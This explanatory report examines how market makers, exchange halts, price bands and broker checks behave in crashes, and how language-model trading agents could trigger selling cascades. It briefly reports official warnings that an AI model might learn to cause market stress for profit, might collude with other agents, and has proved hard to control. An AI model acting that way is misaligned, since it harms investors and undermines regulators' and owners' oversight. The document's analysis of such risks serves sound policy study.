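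Holding shares for longer may have a similar effect. *Electronic Market Makers, Trader Anonymity and Market Fragility* (Raman, Robe and Yadav, 2014) found that electronic market makers with longer trading horizons were much less likely to withdraw under stress. A firm that can wait an hour to resell does not need to find another buyer within seconds.

Slower traders may also be less likely to leave the market at the same time. In *Man vs. Machine*, Raman, Robe and Yadav compared trading on India's National Stock Exchange in May 2006, before it allowed algorithms, with trading in May 2012. Their data identified algorithmic orders within each type of trader, so they could compare, for example, customers who used programs with customers who traded by hand. Under persistent stress, traders using programs cut back more than those trading by hand.

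When one share had an extreme episode, algorithms also traded less in another share of similar size, even if that share was calm. Less algorithmic trading in turn made extreme conditions more likely. This feedback loop in the supply of bids could deepen a crash even if the original sellers had nothing in common.

### Do people judge the situation better?

The best comparison of people and machines comes from US crude-oil futures, where nobody had a duty to quote. During business hours, people could trade these contracts only face to face in a pit until September 2006, when electronic trading began alongside it. Raman and colleagues could therefore compare people in the pit, people trading on the anonymous electronic platform, and fast machines that made more than 2,000 trades a day.

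They tested two kinds of stress, each lasting at least an hour: unusually volatile prices and unusually one-sided customer orders. The table shows how far trading differed from normal between October 2006 and March 2007, in standard deviations.

| Kind of stress | Measure | Fast machines | People in the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High volatility | Share of all trading | −0.340 | −0.009 |
| High volatility | Share supplied through waiting orders or quotes | −0.310 | +0.018 |
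| One-sided customer orders | Share of all trading | −0.108 | −0.002 |
| One-sided customer orders | Share supplied through waiting orders or quotes | −0.065 | −0.065 |

In volatile hours, automated traders' share of trading fell from about 29% to 23%, while human traders in the pit barely changed their behaviour. But when customers' orders were one-sided, the human traders reduced the liquidity they supplied by as much as the automated traders did.

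A duty to trade cannot explain the difference between the two groups in volatile hours, because neither had one. Reputation probably doesn't explain it either. Pit traders could recognise and later punish someone who had exploited inside information, which might have made them more willing to trade. Human traders on the anonymous platform couldn't do this, yet they didn't pull back in volatile hours either.

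That leaves slowness and judgment, which are harder to separate because the people were also the slow traders. People had a clear advantage only in volatile hours, when prices were more likely to be reacting to new information. Slowness alone should have given them a similar advantage in both kinds of stress. CAFRAL's *Liquidity Providers In Extreme Periods* (2024), a later seminar abstract, reports much the same contrast and links it to automation.

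An oil storage shortage provides more evidence that human traders contribute judgment. In the winter of 2008–09, storage tanks were running out of space in Cushing, Oklahoma, where sellers deliver the oil. Prices there began to depend on local conditions that were reported to the public only once a week. The fast machines cut back their trading two to four times as much as they had after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and much more than human traders did. But the human traders may have known more about the tanks, and a machine with the same information might have stayed in the market too.

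A cleaner test, which none of these studies could run, would give fast and slow programs the same information, then compare both with people.

### The closing of the New York floor

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19, creating an unplanned test of the value of having people there. Trading continued electronically, and the designated market makers kept their duties. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compared NYSE shares with similar Nasdaq shares before and after the closure, which helps separate the closure's effect from the pandemic's wider turmoil.

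After the trading floor closed, spreads widened for the NYSE shares and pricing errors rose by 2–6%, according to the University at Buffalo (2023). At the top of that range, a 10-cent error would become 10.6 cents. The researchers concluded from two partial reopenings that people on the floor passed on useful information that algorithms lacked. The first reopening was on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020).

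According to passages from an earlier version, reproduced in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the damage was greatest around the opening and closing auctions, when trading is least routine. But *Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that the NYSE's closing auction worked better while the floor was shut. The exchange normally gives floor brokers special access in the last ten minutes, and their late orders can create imbalances as well as correct them. *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020) also disputed that the NYSE's system calms volatile markets, though Mackintosh was chief economist at Nasdaq, the NYSE's main rival.

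The floor's closure is therefore modest and disputed evidence that people add information. Many floor traders were brokers working for clients, not market makers. The study also measured everyday trading quality, not whether anyone would have bought during a flash crash.

### When AI agents are the customers

Most language-model agents trade for customers, so if many of them sold at once, market makers would receive one-sided customer orders. In the oil market, human traders in the pit had little advantage over machines when customer orders were one-sided.

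A false headline could make matters worse, because market makers can't easily distinguish agents acting on a hoax from investors with real information. In the earlier example, raising the suspected share of informed traders from 20% to 50% lowers the break-even bid by 60 cents, whether or not the suspicion is correct. A person who recognised the hoax could keep bidding. The agents decide over minutes, which may give that person enough time to check a company's website or make a phone call.

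The number of stocks affected also matters. If agents all sell one company's stock on a false report, fast market makers have spare capacity in other stocks. But if risk rules make agents sell the whole market, many stocks fall at once. When many stocks fell at once, the fast firms on Nasdaq took more liquidity than they supplied, and the banks' market makers in Paris sold.

### Market makers that teach themselves

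AI can also do the market maker's job. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England has warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied simulated market makers that learn to set prices through Q-learning. The algorithms learned to protect themselves against informed traders and revised their prices sensibly after each trade, but they charged more than competing market makers should. An earlier version of the paper found that this markup shrank as the number of algorithms grew.

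The markup was larger when profits were a noisier guide to whether a price was good. So the algorithms overcharged most when there were no informed traders, which is when trading should be cheapest.

The simulated algorithms' spreads also responded more strongly to a rise in adverse selection than to a fall. If real market makers learned to respond the same way, a scare could lower their bids quickly, and the bids might not fully recover after it passed. The simulation was not designed to produce a crash, so this weakness is only a possibility. Although such algorithms have learned to price risk, they cannot check whether a headline is true.

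### Could a language model judge the move?

When a price plunges, a market maker's profit depends on judging whether the fall is a mistake. Suppose a $100 share is falling and a market maker can buy it at $95. If the fall is a mistake, the price will return to $100 and the market maker will gain $5. If real news caused the fall, the price will settle at $85 and the market maker will lose $10. Buying is profitable on average only if the chance of a mistake is above two-thirds.

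| Chance that the fall is a mistake | Average result of buying at $95 |
|---|---|
| 50% | Lose $2.50 |
| 67% | Break even |
| 80% | Gain $2.00 |

A market maker that can't tell the difference should therefore stay out. A language model that could read the headline, look for a second source and raise the odds from 50% to 80% would turn a losing purchase into a profitable one. Fixed rules handle this kind of task badly, but language models can at least attempt it. In Wang and Saxena's tests, one model often held its shares because a report needed confirmation, though it accepted other false reports without question.

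Refusing to sell removes a seller from the market, but a market maker also has to buy. For a model to do that, someone must give it capital, let it build up a losing position and resist switching it off as the price drops.

A language model's speed limits how it could respond to a crash. The average French crash lasted nearly ten minutes, which is enough time for a model to read and compare several reports, but the fastest part of the 2010 crash was over in seconds. A firm could use a fast program to quote prices and a language model to adjust the limit on how much the program may buy. For the fastest crashes, the model would have to set that limit beforehand, without knowing why prices would fall.

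Many firms using the same model could also withdraw their bids over the same hoax, which would recreate the original problem on the buying side. Ten people with different sources and experience are less likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

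## Which safeguards would stop a cascade?

Exchange halts can interrupt a market-wide fall or a sudden plunge in one share, but they can miss a fall that builds over several minutes. Selling by language-model agents might build this way. Brokers' checks can catch one faulty program, but not thousands of small orders that each look normal. In simulations, controls on the agents worked best, but regulators have only begun to discuss them.

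### Halting the whole market

US exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close. The table shows the thresholds for an index that closed at 6,000 the day before.

| Fall from previous close | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

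Each of the first two thresholds can halt trading only once a day. If the index hits 5,580 at 11 a.m., trading stops until 11:15, and it stops again only if the index falls to 5,220.

An older version of the rule, which required a 10% fall in the Dow, did not trigger on 6 May 2010. At that day's low, the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below its previous close, so the current rule would have stopped trading. But the current rule does not protect against a crash in a single share, because a company that makes up 1% of the index could lose its entire value and lower the index by only 1%.

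### Price bands for single shares

A second rule, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares. Wang and Saxena's simulated exchange pause copied the version for large companies, which keeps trades within 5% of the five-minute average price. The band is 10% for most other companies and wider for very cheap shares. Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $100:

1. Heavy selling uses up every bid down to $95. Exchanges may not fill orders below that price.
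2. Sellers are now offering shares at $95, and buyers have 15 seconds to take them all.
3. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes.
4. The exchange collects orders during the pause and reopens with an auction, in which everyone trades at a single price.

As in that simulation, a steady fall can stay within the band because the average falls too. A share that loses 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it can fall almost 10% in ten minutes without triggering a trading pause.

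The rule can also delay a justified fall. Suppose real news cuts the share's value from $100 to $70. After the first pause, the auction price can be no lower than $90.25. While there are still too many sellers, the exchange keeps extending the pause by five minutes and lowering the limit by $4.75. It would take about half an hour for the price to reach $70, and the share's owners couldn't sell during that time. Exchanges can avoid some of this delay by halting a share before the company announces important news.

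### When the pauses got in the way

The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds that day. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell 26%, although the index never fell much more than 5%.

Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns. That morning, many shares had not opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not value the funds reliably or offset their risk. Pauses in some assets therefore discouraged buying in others.

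Some pauses also slowed the recovery. Even though bands were then twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, a large fund worth $95 that reopened at $70 could rise only to $77, its upper limit. The exchanges later introduced the gradually widening limits for reopening auctions described above.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because it depends on the official index, which showed a fall of only about 5.3%. The index was still using Friday's prices for shares that had not yet opened. SPY, another fund that tracks the index, fell 7.8%.

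### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

The market-wide halt triggered four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% threshold, and a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended. It is harder to know what would have happened without them. The falls were responses to real news, not flash crashes, and the halts did not reverse them on three of the four days, when the market closed down more than 7%.

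Critics worry that traders who fear being locked in by a halt will sell before prices reach the threshold, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues showed in a theoretical model that a halt can make prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

March 2020 was a poor test of this theory. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after about a second, so traders had little time to rush. Two earlier episodes fit the theory better:

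- **On 27 October 1997**, US trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. When it resumed, the Dow took less than 25 minutes to fall another 200 points and trigger a second halt, which closed the market for the day.
- **In January 2016**, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Both triggered on the first day. Three days later, both triggered again after only about a quarter of an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the rule.

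In both cases the second threshold was less than three percentage points beyond the first, so after the first halt traders knew the next was close. The gap in today's US rule is six percentage points. But traders were already alarmed on all these days, and prices might have fallen just as fast without a second threshold.

The evidence on single shares is mixed too. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) found in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* that pauses on Nasdaq tended to break price trends and helped traders find a new price. But volatility and spreads rose afterwards, and traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause.

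Language-model agents could strengthen the magnet effect, since they can read the rules and might all decide to sell just before a threshold. Wang and Saxena's simulation could not show this behaviour, because its agents did not take halts into account.

### Checks before an order reaches the market

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. They must block orders that would exceed a customer's credit limit or whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, even if the customer supplies the trading software.

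On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, made more than four million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight's checks did not stop the faulty orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The rule was already in force, and in 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, also require firms to test an algorithm before using it and to check that their systems can handle twice the busiest trading of the previous six months. Firms must set limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. They also need a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders.

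A kill function limits the damage from one faulty program, but if many market makers used it at once, it could worsen a crash by cancelling their bids.

### Do these rules reach a customer's agent?

Brokers check orders from a retail customer's agent, but these checks are a weak defence against many agents selling together. Suppose 10,000 agents each sell $1,500 of the same small company's shares. Every order is small, and every customer owns the shares being sold, so no individual order looks wrong. The orders total $15 million, which is three days of normal trading if the share's daily volume is $5 million.

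Robinhood's separate accounts limit each agent to the money its owner deposits there (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). But they don't limit the total that thousands of agents can sell.

The EU's definition of algorithmic trading covers a language-model agent that chooses when and what to trade. But the duties in RTS 6 apply to investment firms, which generally excludes both a person who connects an agent to an ordinary brokerage account and the company that built the language model.

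At least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents That Now Trade* (2026). By then, no regulator had written rules specifically for such agents.

In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about this gap. They pointed out that brokers offering agent trading disclaim responsibility for supervising or auditing the agents. They asked whether using an outside agent reduces a broker's legal duties, when an agent's developer would have to register as an adviser or broker, and whether the SEC had required limits on positions or order sizes. They also asked whether the SEC had studied herding among agents trained on similar data. The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but a blogger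 at elmerdata.ai found no public reply as of 13 August.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also considers liability unresolved. According to Business Quarter, financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Records of these details would help settle disputes and let a broker add up agents' orders in the same share, which it must do before it can limit the total.

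### From monitoring to intervention

Officials and academics worried about uniform models well before language-model agents could trade. In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey argued that wide use of deep learning could make financial firms' decisions more uniform, and that existing regulation would probably not be enough to control the risk. Gensler later chaired the SEC, which in 2023 proposed a rule on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology. The rule mainly addressed conflicts of interest, and the SEC withdrew it in 2025. Foster and Sherman urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised by the rule.

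In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that firms using the same few models or data sets could take similar positions and deepen a shock. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Bank's committee began with monitoring and wanted better information before deciding whether new safeguards were necessary. That October, committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as reported by Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

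Some members of Parliament criticized the Bank of England's approach as too passive, calling it "wait-and-see". The Bank rejected that description and said it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets needed new safeguards of their own. Breeden suggested using simulations to explore whether markets with AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether authorities need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models cause a crash. Breeden also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes.

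An agent with a public objective may lose its owner money by holding on to falling shares to steady the market, and the owner can switch to an agent without that objective. The objective would probably need to apply to everyone, as a speed limit does.

A market-wide switch for AI agents would also be hard to design. Exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, including those running on customers' own computers. A switch that blocked only sales would let agents keep buying, but it would also stop owners who had good reasons to sell.

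Official warnings grew stronger in November 2026. Hall warned that trading agents could collude and amplify volatility, Jakubowski reported. Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) stated that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of them. According to Business Quarter, the committee still considered agents' use limited in the most important financial functions, but wanted safeguards to grow with the agents' authority.

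### The case against new rules

One objection is that existing rules already cover the harm. Market manipulation is illegal whether a person or a program does it, and senior managers at British financial firms are personally accountable for the areas they run. The Bank of England also pointed out that AI could reduce the risk by helping firms avoid forced sales or giving investors more personalised portfolios. The objection is stronger for professional firms than for thousands of retail customers, none of whom breaks a rule or can see what the others' agents are doing.

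Another objection is that the danger is too distant to justify the cost of safeguards. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders at large firms do not expect autonomous trading agents soon, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. However, in the British survey in which 2% of respondents reported broadly autonomous agents, 46% had deployed agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, but they suggest that firms could expand agents' authority quickly once they trusted them.

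Forcing traders to use different models could also make prices less accurate. Some models priced shares better than others in Ross and colleagues' simulations, and a variety rule could limit use of the best one. Kohli found that using different models had little benefit, except when one provider's model failed. There is therefore a better case for requiring backup providers than for requiring variety in everyday trading.

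### Trading in periodic auctions

Exchanges could instead match all orders in periodic auctions, collecting them for a fixed time and then filling as many as possible at a single price. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed auctions about every tenth of a second in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), mainly to stop firms from competing on tiny differences in speed.

Suppose a share trades at $100 and every 1,000 shares of net selling lower its price by 10 cents. Agents sell 20,000 shares, and half a minute later other traders buy 15,000. In continuous trading, the price falls to $98 and then recovers to $99.50. An auction held once a minute combines the orders, so the price goes straight to $99.50. A stop-loss at $98.50 would trigger in continuous trading but not in the auction.

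The auction helps only because buyers arrive before it ends. If nobody buys, the price still falls to $98. The time between auctions therefore matters. Auctions every tenth of a second would do almost nothing about agents whose orders arrive over four minutes, while auctions every few minutes would make everyone wait for a price and make it harder for market makers to offset their risks elsewhere. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Exchanges can limit these problems by using auctions only after a sharp fall, as US exchanges already do when they reopen a paused share.

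### What each safeguard would cost

The options act at different points in a cascade, and each has a weakness.

| Safeguard | Acts on | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Price | A crash in one share | Nobody can sell shares during the halt |
| Price band for each share | Price | A steady fall over several minutes | Slower response to real news |
| Broker's check on each order | Orders | Many small orders that add up | Blocks some genuine orders |
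| Cap on agents' combined orders | Orders | Selling by everyone else | Some owners must wait |
| Position and loss limits that halt an agent | Positions | Sales made before any loss | Stops purchases as well as sales |
| Varied risk-rule settings | Positions | A shock large enough to trigger every rule | Some customers get later protection |
| Automatic freeze for each agent | Timing | Agents without the freeze | False alarms |
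| Trades spread over time | Timing | A fall that outlasts the delay | Owners may sell at worse prices |
| Periodic auctions | Timing | Selling with no buyers | Everyone waits for a price |
| Limit on one model's share of users | Choice of model | News that misleads every model | Some owners must use a worse model |

Wang and Saxena's results support using the automatic freeze to stop a crash after a false headline. Kohli's results suggest that selling that lasts several days is better countered by combining varied risk rules with staged trades and a cap on the agents' share of trading.

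A loss limit should halt the agent without selling its holdings, because forced sales made the simulated crashes far worse. A cap should be based on a share's normal trading volume, because one based on current volume would loosen during a burst of "hot potato" trading, as Waddell & Reed's sales target rose in 2010. Freezes should end at different times. If every agent stops for exactly ten minutes and still treats the headline as true afterwards, the delayed orders could arrive together.
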